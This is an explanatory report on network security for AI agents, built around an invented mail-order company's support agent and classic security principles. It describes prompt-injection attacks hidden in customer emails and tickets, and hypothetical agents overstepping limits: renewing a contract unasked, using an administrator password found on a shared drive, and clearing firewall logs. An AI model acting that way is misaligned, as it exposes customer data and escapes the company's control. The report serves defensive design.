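# Securing AI agents on shared computer networks

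## What does it mean to run AI agents on a shared network?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with little or no human approval of each step. A chatbot's text goes to a person who decides what to do with it, whereas an agent may open a mailbox, query a database or change a file before anyone reviews its output. The machine that makes these connections is usually on a network that already carries payroll, printing and email. A network is shared when agents use the same links, machines or accounts as other work. The alternative, dedicated infrastructure, reserves network equipment, machines and accounts for the agents. It costs more and can cut them off from the systems they need.

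Security staff have defended shared networks for decades, and much of what they know applies to AI agents. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked developers, users and researchers for evidence on agent security. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that respondents widely agreed that agents bring new kinds of threat, and that established security principles still apply but need adapting. The respondents were self-selected, so this is only informed opinion.

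### Models, harnesses and tools

A language model takes in text and produces text. It can't open a file or query a database by itself. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. This software is more commonly called a harness, and it connects the model to its instructions, tools and execution environment. *Components of A Coding Agent*, by the machine-learning writer Raschka, describes an agent more briefly as a loop that keeps calling a model inside an environment.

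According to OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, a harness doesn't inherently isolate anything. Isolation depends on the environment in which the harness runs and on the controls around it. The word "harness" is misleading because it suggests restraint.

A tool is one operation that the harness offers to the model, such as looking up an order or running a command. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, describes tool use as a contract. The developer describes each tool and its inputs, the model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, and other software performs the operation.

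### An invented company and one request

An invented mail-order company has 300 staff, 400 devices on one undivided network, three servers and two IT staff. Its support agent reads customer email, looks up orders and drafts replies, and a member of the support team checks each draft before sending it. The agent's harness runs on one of the servers in a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. The harness needs to connect to four destinations.

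| Destination | Where it is | What the agent does there |
|---|---|---|
| Mail server | Inside the company | Reads customers' messages |
| Orders database | Inside the company | Looks up orders |
| Ticketing system | Inside the company | Records the case and saves the draft reply |
| Model provider's interface | On the internet | Sends text to the model and receives its output |

Suppose a customer writes to ask what has happened to order 48213.

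1. The harness fetches the message from the mail server and sends it to the model provider, together with the company's instructions and the list of tools.
2. The model returns a request for the order-lookup tool. The request has three parts, which Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lists as a unique identifier, the name of the tool and the input. Here the input is the order number.
3. The harness extracts the order number, logs in to the orders database with a password that the company gave it, and runs the query.
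4. The harness sends the provider a new request with the earlier messages, the model's response and the result from the database.
5. The model either requests another tool, which takes the loop back to step 3, or writes the reply. The harness saves the reply as a draft in the ticketing system.

The model runs on the provider's computers and never connects to the database itself. Every connection inside the company comes from the virtual machine, so in practice the agent is, to anyone guarding the network, that machine plus the passwords it holds. The login at step 3 looks the same whether the model was answering the customer's question or following somebody else's instructions. Even in normal operation, a customer's record has left the company by step 4.

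Some tools don't follow this path. For example, Anthropic runs web search and web page retrieval on its own servers, and the results reach the model without first passing through the customer's harness. Only the connection to Anthropic would pass through the customer's firewall, regardless of which pages the model retrieved.

### The networking involved

Every device on a network has an address, a number that other devices use to send it data. Programs mostly work with names, so before the virtual machine can contact the model provider, it sends the provider's name to a name server and gets an address back. This step is called name lookup, and almost every connection to the internet starts with it.

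A firewall checks connections against a list of rules and passes or blocks them, but it can only act on traffic that goes through it. In the invented company, the only firewall sits between the office network and the internet, so a laptop in accounts can connect to the orders database without going through it. Segmentation would change that by dividing the network into parts, or segments, and letting traffic pass between them only where a rule allows it. The company's whole network is currently a single segment.

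Internal traffic runs between the company's own devices, while outbound traffic goes to the internet. Small offices tend to block unexpected connections from outside but let nearly everything out, which suits people browsing the web much better than it suits an agent. NVIDIA's AI red team, whose staff attack systems with permission, found four recurring failures in the agents they assessed, including missing limits on outbound traffic.

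A credential is a password, key or token that a program uses to prove its identity. Network rules determine whether the virtual machine can connect to the orders database, and the credential determines what it can do once connected. If the network has no internal rules, access within it depends almost entirely on credentials.

### Steering the agent through what it reads

The support agent reads mail from anyone who has the address, so an attacker needs no password or prior access to the network. A message might complain about a late parcel and add, in white text on a white background, an instruction to look up other customers' orders and put their names and addresses in the reply. This attack is called prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Barracuda,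 a security vendor, has already found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as human readers.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that comparing the two attacks is dangerous. In SQL injection, the older attack, a visitor types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers fixed this by passing the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the text can never act as a command. David C argues that a language model has no such separation to enforce. It receives the company's instructions and the customer's email as one run of text, from which it predicts the next token (a word or part of one). Developers can label the email as data, train models to favour their own instructions, or scan for suspicious content, but these measures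 only lower the odds that an attack succeeds. A filter that looks for known phrases is especially weak, because an attacker can reword the instruction endlessly.

A confused deputy is a privileged program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. David C prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable" deputy, so a designer should assume that injection will sometimes work and plan for the worst an attacker could do with the agent's tools. He also repeats a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes content from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's.

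The rule is attractive but hard to apply to the support agent. A stranger who sends an email has no right to query the orders database, yet the agent can't answer anyone without querying it. Customers have a claim to see their own orders, so a narrower version of the rule could allow the agent to look up only those. Something other than the model would then have to check that the sender is that customer.

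An attack may also leave no trace that the user would notice. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail. A fake marketing message tells the assistant to mark a critical deadline notice as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user gets a tidy summary that omits the deadline. In the researchers' public competition, all 13 models, from the 2025 generation, gave way to some attacks, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts. The researchers treat these results as an upper bound, and contestants knew far more about their targets than a real attacker would. Even a 0.5% success rate is a concern for a mailbox, though, because an attacker can send more emails for free.

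### Harm without an attacker

An agent can also do damage when nobody is trying to make it do so. NIST's page about the request for evidence describes models that may harm security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs". OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor and the amount may both be within the rules, but renewal commits the organisation to a contract, which was not part of the task. An employee would probably have asked someone first, and conventional software would have stopped because no rule covered the case.

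The support agent's errors might be more mundane. For example, a customer mistypes an order number and the lookup returns nothing, so the agent searches by surname instead. The draft then contains a different customer's address, and a tired colleague sends it.

A worse incident is possible if the harness gives the model a more general tool, such as one that runs commands on the virtual machine. Suppose the database password has expired. The agent searches the company's shared drive, finds an administrator's password in a spreadsheet, and uses it to finish the job. A filter on incoming mail would not have prevented this, because the customer's message was harmless.

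### An attack from the next machine

If someone in accounts opens a malicious attachment, an attacker may take control of their laptop. If that laptop shares a network segment with the agent's virtual machine, the attacker can try the machine's remote-login service or look for the agent's credentials. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, co-written with cyber agencies from four other countries, warns particularly about stolen keys. Keys are easiest to steal when an organisation never changes them, shares them between agents or protects them poorly. An attacker with a stolen key can act as the agent, and the audit logs may look legitimate. Attackers can also read, alter or fake messages between components that communicate over insecure protocols.

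The attacker can also use the laptop for a less noticeable attack by logging in as the employee and typing a hidden instruction into a ticket that the agent will later read. This is also prompt injection, but it comes from inside the network and doesn't pass through the mail server.

Problems can also spread the other way. The same guidance describes a scenario similar to the invented company's, in which an agent sorts customer support tickets and retrieves account information. An attacker compromises a third-party scheduling component and gains access to sensitive account functions because the agent checks permissions only at start-up. Little separates that agent from the ones handling billing and refunds, so the attacker moves on to those. Moving from one compromised machine or account to others on the same network is called lateral movement, and an undivided network makes it easy in either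 direction.

NIST's request draws the boundaries a little differently. It focuses on risks that come from the model and sets aside those that agents share with other software, which would include much of the attack from the laptop. It also lists models with planted backdoors. On the network, a backdoored model would look much like an agent under prompt injection, but there might be no suspicious email to find.

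### How much harm is possible

OpenAI proposes three measures for comparing deployments. An agent's *reachable surface* is all the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take, and the places it can connect to. The *effective blast radius* is the harm the agent could still do with the enforced controls in place. The *maximum completed effect* is the most serious outcome the agent can bring about before an independent person or system has to make another decision.

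On the design drawing, the support agent's reachable surface has four destinations. But its virtual machine can connect to about 400 devices and any internet address that the firewall allows. Which count applies depends on the threat. An attacker who can only send email is limited to the tools in the harness, and if those are narrow, four destinations is about right. If the harness has a tool for running commands, or the attacker has taken over the virtual machine, the attacker can reach everything the virtual machine can, except what other machines block without a password.

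Subtracting the controls that the company enforces gives the effective blast radius. The main control is the person who sends the replies. An instruction telling the agent to look up only the sender's own order doesn't count, since the model may not follow it, and OpenAI calls instructions alone a weak defence. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts responses. Approval can stop a message from going out, but it can't undo the agent's access to sensitive records it has already read, and it doesn't close other permitted routes. For example, if the ticketing system automatically emails customers whenever a ticket changes, anything the agent writes in a ticket may go out without approval.

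The maximum completed effect therefore turns on details that look minor:

- With narrow tools and automatic emails switched off, the worst outcome is probably a misleading draft or ticket, plus customer records that the agent had no reason to read and that have now gone to the model provider.
- With automatic emails on, the agent can disclose one customer's address to another.
- With a command tool and open outbound traffic, it can copy every order that its database account can read to an address anywhere in the world.

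The model is the same in all three cases. Nobody can reverse the disclosures. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A company that followed this advice literally would probably not deploy the support agent, because customers' names and addresses are hard to call non-sensitive.

### Running on a network and running the network

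Like a payroll program, the support agent opens network connections but has no authority over the switches and firewalls that carry them. Other agents administer networks. They install updates, change firewall rules or configure servers, so they need access to the management plane, the interfaces through which staff configure such equipment. In an example from the guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an organisation gives an update agent broad permission to write files on company devices. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a security patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. If the support agent leaked the orders table, the record of the leak would be on equipment it can't configure, whereas an administering agent may be able to reach the logs and the firewall rules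 itself.

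## Why not build a separate network for the agents?

An undivided network can let an attacker move between a laptop and the agent. The obvious remedy is to give the agents their own network. For the mail-order company, this would mean buying a second set of nearly everything in its server room: switches to connect the machines, firewalls, servers for the harness, backup storage, monitoring and a directory (the system that holds accounts and checks passwords). It would need accelerators, the specialised processors that run language models, only if it stopped using the model provider and ran a model itself. The two IT staff would have to look after all of it.

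### What a second network would cost

The prices below are assumptions, and real quotes could easily differ by half. An IT employee costs the company $110,000 a year, including taxes and benefits, and works 220 days, or $500 a day. That is roughly in line with pay in other small organisations. CoSN's *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026), a survey of technology leaders in US school systems, found that 53% of those in very small districts earned less than $100,000.

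| Item | To buy and set up | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Two switches | $4,000 | $500 |
| Two firewalls, in case one fails | $6,000 | $3,000 |
| Two servers | $24,000 | $2,000 |
| Directory | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Backup storage | $6,000 | $1,500 |
| Monitoring | $3,000 | $4,000 |
| Staff time (40 days, then 50 days a year) | $20,000 | $25,000 |
| Total | $65,000 | $37,000 |

This comes to $176,000 over three years. Adding a server with accelerators, at an assumed $60,000 plus $6,000 a year, would raise the total to $254,000.

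Hardening the existing network needs much less equipment. The company would buy one internal firewall ($3,000, then $1,500 a year) and storage for logs ($2,000, then $500 a year). Its staff would spend 20 days dividing the network into segments, limiting outbound traffic and narrowing the agent's credentials, and then 12 days a year on upkeep. The three-year cost is $39,000. If the existing switches were too old to support segments, replacing ten of them at $1,500 each, with five days of work, would raise the total to $56,500.

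On these figures, the second network costs about four and a half times as much as hardening. Even if the equipment cost half the assumed price and upkeep took half the assumed days, the second network would still cost more than hardening, at $116,000. The assumed server price may be too low, since CoSN mentions increases in server costs as an unplanned expense for schools.

More than half of the $176,000 is staff time, which a small organisation may find harder to supply than money. In the first year, the second network would take 90 days, about a fifth of the two IT staff's working time, compared with 32 days for hardening.

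### Connections that have to stay

Even if the company pays for a separate network, a customer's question about order 48213 still arrives on the mail server, the order is still in the orders database, and the support team still works in the ticketing system. Those three systems have to stay on the shared network because other staff use them, so the separate network needs a connection to each one.

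A malicious email would still arrive through the first of these connections. If it led the agent to look up other customers' orders, the agent would send those queries through the second. The new switches and servers would not stop this attack. They would help if an attacker took over the agent's machine, because it could no longer contact 400 devices, but a well-configured segment on the old network would also block that contact.

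The company could copy the orders table to the second network every night and remove the live connection. The agent's answers would be up to a day out of date, so it couldn't tell a customer whether a parcel left this morning. The company would also have a second copy of its customers' addresses to protect.

The problem is much older than AI agents. Rushby and Randell, in *A Distributed Secure System* (1983), considered computers that hold military secrets at different classification levels. One existing practice was to dedicate a whole system to one level and to the people cleared for it. They objected to the cost of the extra systems, but their main objection was that people with different clearances need to share some information in a controlled way, and a dedicated system doesn't let them.

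### Old systems and small teams

An organisation may also be unable to move or harden the systems that its agent needs. Queensland Audit Office's *Information systems 2025* (2025) covers 57 systems used by Queensland government departments. Half are past their expected lifespan, and suppliers no longer provide security updates for them. Some can't meet the departments' own password rules, and some can't record what their users do. If an agent queried a system that can't record its users' actions, nobody could check afterwards which records the agent had read unless another component kept a log.

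Replacing old computer systems is slow even for a state government. In 2012 a review found that Queensland's driver licensing system, in use since 1993, would reach the end of its life in 2017 and cost A$60 million to replace. By early 2024 the government had spent more than A$7 million on scoping and planning, and it then announced another A$8 million to explore the options. Queensland's health department still uses patient-administration and pathology systems that the same review listed for replacement by 2022. An agent that looked up patients' appointments would have to query the old patient-administration system whichever network the agent was on.

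The UK has similar trouble. Civil Service World's *Government must address cyber security staffing shortage, NAO warns* reports that central government had about 228 significant legacy systems in March 2024, and that departments lacked fully funded plans to fix half of them. These departments are large and have far bigger budgets than the mail-order company.

Most of the evidence about smaller organizations concerns staffing and unfinished work. In a CoSN survey with 607 responses in early 2026, 65% of technology leaders reported too few cybersecurity staff, and 65% named the lack of a dedicated budget as a barrier. Among very small districts, with fewer than 1,750 pupils, 78% had one to three IT staff, much like the mail-order company. Only 34% of all respondents reported a shortage of staff for general technical support, which includes network administration. People who can decide what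 a firewall should allow therefore seem scarcer than people who can run a network, and a second network would require more of those decisions. Leaders chose whether to answer the survey, so the percentages may not represent all districts.

Local councils in Australia have trouble keeping up with the networks they already run, and a council in that position would probably neglect a second network too. IDM's *WA Local Governments Lag on Cyber, Audit Warns* (2026) describes an audit of 68 local government bodies in Western Australia that found 333 weaknesses, about 60% of them left over from earlier years. Access management had the most weaknesses. In New South Wales, the Audit Office's *Auditor General's message* lists significant deficiencies in councils' cyber security for 2025 and concerns about some councils' finances.

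### Four kinds of separation

Several arrangements are cheaper than a second network but still provide some separation. Rushby and Randell offer a way to compare them that starts by distinguishing separation, which keeps activities apart, from mediation, which decides what may pass between them. Mediation uses a small trusted component that checks each request against a policy. Rushby had already proposed building secure systems by combining the two in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (1981). Many earlier designs had used one mechanism for both, which Rushby and Randell considered a weakness. Treating separation as its own problem let them choose among four ways of achieving it.

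**Physical separation** gives each activity its own equipment. A server that runs only the support agent is physically separate from the one that runs payroll, even if both plug into the same switch.

**Temporal separation** means running activities at different times on the same equipment, which staff or software reset in between. The company could restore the agent's virtual machine to a clean copy after every ticket, removing any malicious file from one customer's email before the next customer's email arrived. The reset gives no protection while the agent is working on a ticket. It also can't remove text that the agent has saved in the ticketing system, where the agent may read it again.

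**Logical separation** uses software to divide one machine so that programs run as if they were on different machines. Rushby and Randell relied on a *separation kernel*, a small program that does nothing else, because small programs are easier to verify. The software that runs virtual machines today does a similar job but is usually far larger. They also describe a subtle leak in which one program signals a secret to another on the same machine by changing something both can see, such as the amount of free disk space. This leak matters less to a mail-order company that lets its agent contact any internet address, because data can leak more easily that way.

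**Cryptographic separation** uses encryption and checksums to separate different uses of the same cable or disk. An infected laptop could no longer read the agent's traffic or alter it without detection, but might still disrupt it. Encryption doesn't constrain the agent, which has to hold the keys to do its work.

Rushby and Randell combined all four kinds of separation. Separate equipment for everything would have cost too much, so they physically separated only the ordinary computers and the processors that ran the trusted components. Between each ordinary computer and the network they placed a small trusted device, which at first let that computer communicate only with computers handling the same class of information. The ordinary computers needed no modification, and Rushby and Randell assumed that none of them was trustworthy.

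That assumption suits AI agents well, since nobody can guarantee what a model will do after reading a hostile email. The design also assumes that the computers have no other way to communicate. If the agent's machine and an accounts machine both wrote to the same backup disk, data could pass between them through the disk, bypassing the trusted devices.

The company's options can now be put in rough order, from most separate to least.

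| Option | Kind of separation | What stays shared |
|---|---|---|
| Second network | Physical | Mail, orders and tickets; the internet line; the IT staff |
| Own server in its own segment | Physical for the machine, logical for the network | The above, plus switches, internal firewall and directory |
| Virtual machine in its own segment | Logical | The above, plus the server's processor, memory and disks |
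| Own account on a machine used for other work | Logical, within one operating system | The above, plus the operating system and the network segment |
| An employee's account on that employee's computer | None | Everything the employee can reach |

Resetting a machine between jobs and encrypting its traffic can strengthen any of the first four. The company currently has a weaker version of the third row, because its virtual machine shares a segment with everything else. The $39,000 includes putting that machine in its own segment. A dedicated server for the agent would add about $25,000 over three years, assuming $12,000 for the server, $1,000 a year for support, and five days of work at the start and five more each year.

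### Renting the agent's environment

A company can also rent a platform on which the provider runs both the harness and the machine underneath it. To the company, this looks like inexpensive physical separation, because the agent no longer runs on its premises. An attacker who took over the rented machine would not find 400 devices on the same network. But the provider may run many customers' agents on the same hardware, with only logical separation between them.

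The company still has to let the platform reach its mail, orders and tickets. It could use a connector, a program on its own network that accepts the platform's requests. OpenAI points out that the customer remains responsible for such a connector even when a remote agent initiates the request. According to OpenAI, the provider is generally responsible for securing the platform and isolating customers from each other. The customer still decides who may use the agent, what data it may access and when someone must approve an action. If the platform stores the company's passwords, the provider has to protect them, but the company has to make sure they don't give too much access.

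A connector that can contact the whole internal network would undo most of the benefit of a separate network. The connector needs its own segment and narrow credentials, so the company would still pay for much of the hardening. At an assumed $500 a month, the subscription would add $18,000 over three years.

Renting also requires the company to check a supplier, and larger organisations often do this badly. The Queensland Audit Office found that public bodies often gave IT service providers full access to their systems without checking whether the providers needed it. Many also did not regularly check that the providers' security worked. A company with two IT staff is unlikely to inspect a platform closely, but it needs no special expertise to refuse to give the platform an administrator's password.

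### The case for paying anyway

The audits that make a second network look unaffordable also give reason to doubt that hardening the shared one would work. Segmentation works only if somebody writes the rules correctly and keeps them correct for years. iTnews' *WA local gov entity lost $350,000 in phishing attack* reports that one Western Australian council had not effectively restricted traffic between its public lending library and its internal systems, so people could reach those systems from the library. The auditors in Queensland also found software accounts, the kind an agent would use, that had weak passwords and more access than they needed.

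Physical separation is easier to check. A mistaken firewall rule cannot join two networks that have no cable between them. The support agent's network would still need a few connections, but an auditor could examine three of them in an afternoon, whereas the rules of a large shared network may take weeks to understand. Staff could also disconnect the agents in an emergency without interrupting payroll.

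The cost per agent also falls as the company adds more agents. If five agents used the second network and its upkeep stayed the same, each would cost about $35,000 over three years. But those five agents would then share a network, which creates a smaller version of the original problem.

Official advice supports some form of separation. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner cyber agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance tell organisations to "separate high-risk agents into distinct domains" and to place agents where they can't write to logs. The agencies assume agents will sometimes behave unexpectedly, and put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency until standards mature.

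However, the guidance doesn't require a domain to have its own switches and servers, so a segment with its own accounts and an internal firewall could reasonably count as a domain. The advice also fits poorly with the agencies' recommendation to use agents only for low-risk tasks, which would rule out high-risk agents altogether. It is most useful to organisations that have decided to run a high-risk agent anyway, and for them a virtual machine on an undivided network is clearly not enough.

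### When separation is worth its price

The test starts from the maximum completed effect, which is the worst an agent can do before the next independent decision. The company should work this out as if it had already hardened the network, because the cheap controls may remove the worst outcomes. It should then ask how much of the remaining harm depends on a path that separation would close. Harm that passes through the mail, orders and ticketing connections doesn't count, because those connections would remain after separation.

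For the harm that does count, separation pays for itself when

*reduction in probability × loss > extra cost*

with all three measured over the same period. The second network costs $137,000 more than hardening over three years. For the loss, the company could begin with the British Library, which suffered a cyberattack in October 2023. National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025) puts the directly attributable costs at £600,000, or about $800,000 at an assumed $1.33 to the pound. This leaves out indirect losses, and a mail-order company's loss could be much smaller or larger.

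If the loss would be $800,000, the second network would have to lower the probability of such an incident by about 17 percentage points over three years to break even. If the probability after hardening is already below 17%, the second network can't pay for itself even by preventing every incident. A dedicated server costs $25,000 extra and would have to lower the probability by only about three points. Nobody has reliable probabilities to put into this formula. The success rates from the prompt injection competition, for example, are per attempt, so they are a poor guide to how often a small company will suffer a serious loss. The formula still shows how large the risk would have to be to justify the expense.

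If the support agent has narrow tools and automatic emails are switched off, it clearly fails the test for a separate network. A second network would not stop it from writing a misleading draft or sending customer records to the model provider unnecessarily. If the agent has a command tool and open outbound traffic, the company should remove the tool and restrict the traffic before it considers buying switches for a second network.

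The formula stops being a good guide when a loss would bankrupt the organisation or injure someone, because a low average loss over many years does not undo the first such event. For example, a hospital agent that processes discharge letters might share a network segment with infusion pumps it has no reason to contact. Separating them is worth paying a lot for, even if the probability of harm is small. A separate network would not prevent harm if the agent's task were to change medication orders, because the agent would need the same connection to do its job. The hospital would need independent approval before each change, or it should not give the agent that task.

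## Which design principles apply when the network must be shared?

On a shared network, the support agent works next to systems it could damage. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted a safe way to share computers among people with different security clearances, the problem that Rushby and Randell later took up. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) estimated that secure sharing might cut the cost of running the Air Force's classified computers by 20 to 40%. That study and two papers from the next three years contain most of the principles that matter here.

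### Stopping a program from leaking

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how someone can run an untrusted program on private data without the program passing the data to the program's owner. If such a program does its job badly, the output shows evidence of it, but a leak usually leaves none.

Lampson listed ways a program could leak data. It could save the data in a file that its owner can read, send it in a message, or encode it in the bill for its services. The bill is a legitimate channel because it has a proper purpose. The program could also vary its load on the machine so that another program can read a signal in the slowdowns. This is a covert channel, one not intended to carry information.

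Legitimate channels matter most for the support agent, whose reply could carry another customer's address.

The simplest solution is total isolation, in which the confined program may not call any other program. Lampson found this "quite impractical", and it would leave the support agent unable to look up an order. He proposed other rules:

- **No memory.** The program keeps nothing from one call to the next. The company would start each ticket with a fresh conversation and a clean virtual machine.
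- **Transitivity.** If the program calls another program, that one must be either trusted or confined too. A ticketing system that automatically emails customers is neither.
- **Masking.** The person using the program determines what goes into its permitted channels. The company could take the recipient's address from the order record, so that the agent never chooses where a reply goes.

Masking can't cover the body of the reply, because writing it is the agent's job. Lampson's less demanding alternative for covert channels, limiting how much data can pass, wouldn't help much either, because a 1,600-character reply can hold 20 names and addresses at 80 characters each. Somebody still has to control what the agent can read.

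### Checking every request

Anderson proposed the *reference monitor* for shared systems. It checks each attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. The list works like a grid, with programs and users as rows, the things they might use as columns, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

The mechanism that does the checking has to meet three requirements:

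1. Nobody can tamper with it.
2. It runs on every access, without exception.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson applied these requirements to a commercial Honeywell system. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but stopped checking whenever the operating system acted on the user's behalf. The operating system had at least 200,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely, and testers had already broken into it several times.

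The mail-order company could build a small reference monitor for its orders. A short lookup program on the database server would hold the database password, and the agent would have to request orders through that program, supplying the identifier of the email it was answering. The program would get the sender's address from the mail server and return only orders registered to that address. This program is an enforcement point, a component outside the agent that allows or blocks each of the agent's requests.

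Anderson also warned that there is "little chance" of making a system secure by retrofit, but he made an exception for systems that only answer queries. Such a system could run on existing equipment if it checked every reference to the data and its users could not write their own programs, which might let them get around the checks. This is a strong argument against giving the support agent a tool that runs arbitrary commands. Even without that tool, the company would still be trusting the old database software underneath, as Anderson acknowledged of his own example.

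### Eight principles and eight rules

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles because no known method could keep every security flaw out of a large system.

| Principle | Meaning | Rule for the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | Keep protection small and simple | One short program looks up orders, using one fixed query |
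| Fail-safe defaults | Refuse access unless a rule permits it | The virtual machine can contact its four destinations and nothing else |
| Complete mediation | Check every access | The lookup program checks who owns the order at every lookup |
| Open design | Don't depend on a secret design | The controls still work if an attacker has read the agent's instructions and tool list |
| Separation of privilege | Require two keys where feasible | A reply goes out only when an employee releases it from their own account |
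| Least privilege | Give each program only what its job needs | The lookup program can read order and delivery details, but not payment details, and can't change anything |
| Least common mechanism | Minimise the components that several users depend on | No other program uses the agent's virtual machine or accounts |
| Psychological acceptability | Make protection easy to use correctly | The reviewer sees the draft beside the customer's email and the order |

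Universities still teach the list. Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, reprinted the original explanations of the first six principles for a security course, and those explanations show why the rules take this form. For example, if a firewall permits only four destinations and someone forgets one, the agent stops working and staff notice within minutes. If the firewall instead blocks a list of known bad destinations and someone forgets one, everything works normally and nobody notices. Simplicity matters for a similar reason. Ordinary use doesn't reveal an unwanted path into a system, so someone has to find it by inspection, which is only practical when the design is small.

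Separation of privilege is meant to prevent any single deception from being enough to cause harm. A reviewer who reads only the draft doesn't provide much separation, because an agent fooled by an email may still write a plausible draft. The reviewer needs to compare the draft with the order.

### Zero trust

These early designs mostly concerned a single computer, but zero trust applies similar ideas to a whole network. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020) describes it as a set of concepts for making accurate, least-privilege decisions about each request on "a network viewed as compromised". A device is not trusted simply for being inside the building, unlike the laptop in accounts on the mail-order company's undivided network.

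In NIST's model, a policy decision point decides whether to grant a request, and a policy enforcement point carries out the decision. A lookup of order 48213 might go as follows:

1. The harness asks for the order, presenting the agent's credential and the identifier of the email.
2. The enforcement point holds the request and passes the details to the decision point.
3. The decision point checks the credential, the condition of the agent's machine and the sender's claim to the order. It then answers yes or no.
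4. If the answer is yes, the enforcement point lets that one request through. The next lookup starts again from step 1.

At the mail-order company, the lookup program could do both jobs. NIST expects most organisations to introduce zero trust one use at a time and to combine it with conventional perimeter defences for some time. This is realistic for two IT staff, who could start with the orders database and leave the printers as they are.

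However, zero trust tends to make the checking mechanism larger. NIST suggests considering the time, the requester's location and the state of the device. Each of these needs another source of data and more code, which makes Anderson's third requirement harder to meet.

### What agents change

A conventional program with a database password does what its developers wrote, so a company can infer the purpose of a query from the program that sent it. An agent chooses its queries at run time, so its credential identifies the agent but not the purpose of a query. OpenAI therefore separates the credential from the authority to do a task.

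In the arrangement OpenAI describes, each new task gets a token tied to the agent's runtime and to the person or system that started the task. The token records the permitted purpose and scope. The harness exchanges it for a short-lived credential that works only for a particular resource and action. For the support agent, that credential might allow it to read one customer's orders for ten minutes. The token's issuer must set its scope without relying on the model's description of the email, because a hidden instruction could alter that description.

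Instructions in a prompt don't provide this kind of limit. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Ring-0 by Default* that prompt rules meet none of Anderson's three requirements. For example, a later email can change how the model responds to a rule, and nobody can test every email the model might receive. Such rules are still worth including because they may reduce mistakes.

Automation also weakens controls that only slow an attacker down. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* covers the eight principles and a further one that Saltzer and Schroeder considered, *work factor*, which compares the effort needed to defeat a control with the attacker's resources. Suppose an internal system has a six-digit access code and no limit on guesses. A person trying one code every five seconds would need 58 days to try them all, but a program making 100 guesses a second would need less than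 three hours. Locking the account after ten wrong guesses would leave either attacker with a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing the code.

Filters for prompt injection have the same weakness. Suppose each malicious email has a 0.5% chance of working, the lowest success rate in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran. If attempts were independent, 139 emails would give the attacker slightly better than even odds of at least one success, and 500 would give a 92% chance. Real attempts aren't, so these figures are rough. Slowing an attacker still gives defenders time to respond if somebody is watching, but a company with two IT staff probably has nobody watching at night.

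### OpenAI's five principles

OpenAI offers five principles for companies that deploy agents, and most of them have clear predecessors.

| OpenAI's principle | Closest older idea | What is different for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Treat agents as identifiable actors | Anderson's assumption that the system always knows who its users are | Separate records of the responsible person, the agent, the runtime and the task |
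| Constrain authority to the task at hand | Least privilege | Permissions change with each task |
| Assume context is untrusted | Lampson's distrust of borrowed programs | Text that the agent reads can redirect it |
| Enforce boundaries and observe actions | Reference monitor and complete mediation | Controls must work even when the agent is mistaken or misaligned |
| Deploy with a plan | None of the eight | The company considers where the agent runs and what it can access |

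The principle about context is the most important addition. Lampson worried that an untrusted program would misuse data, and Anderson worried that a malicious user would misuse a program. With an agent, the company may trust both the software and the employee who runs it, yet a customer's email can still make the agent act against their interests. OpenAI therefore says that untrusted content must never be able to authorise a consequential action by itself.

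The five principles include neither simplicity nor open design. OpenAI recommends putting controls as close as possible to what they limit, such as a payment threshold in the payment system, and this often leads to small, testable checks. But it also suggests "guardian agents", which use a model to evaluate another agent's requests. A guardian agent may notice something odd that a fixed rule would miss, but nobody can analyse it completely, and an attacker may be able to influence it through the text it reviews. OpenAI accepts that advisory checks should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically.

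### Is it enough to confine the agent?

The usual way to contain an untrusted program is to run the whole program in a sandbox, which restricts the files, system calls and connections it can use. An agent is also a program, so a sandbox seems a natural starting point. The company doesn't have to understand how the agent works, and the sandbox can stay in place when the agent's software changes. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes products that wrap an existing agent in a secure environment because adding security to the agent itself is difficult and error-prone.

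Li and colleagues object that a sandbox adds protection around an agent but leaves its inside unchanged. They argue that a modern agent does the work of an operating system, the software that shares a computer's processor, memory and files among programs. An agent fits their definition if it divides the machine's resources among several activities, controls access to them through a fixed set of tools, and keeps information that affects later sessions. Operating systems also keep programs from interfering with one another, but the researchers found little comparable protection inside agents. They searched current agents for 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. Only 11 had a full equivalent, and 65 were missing.

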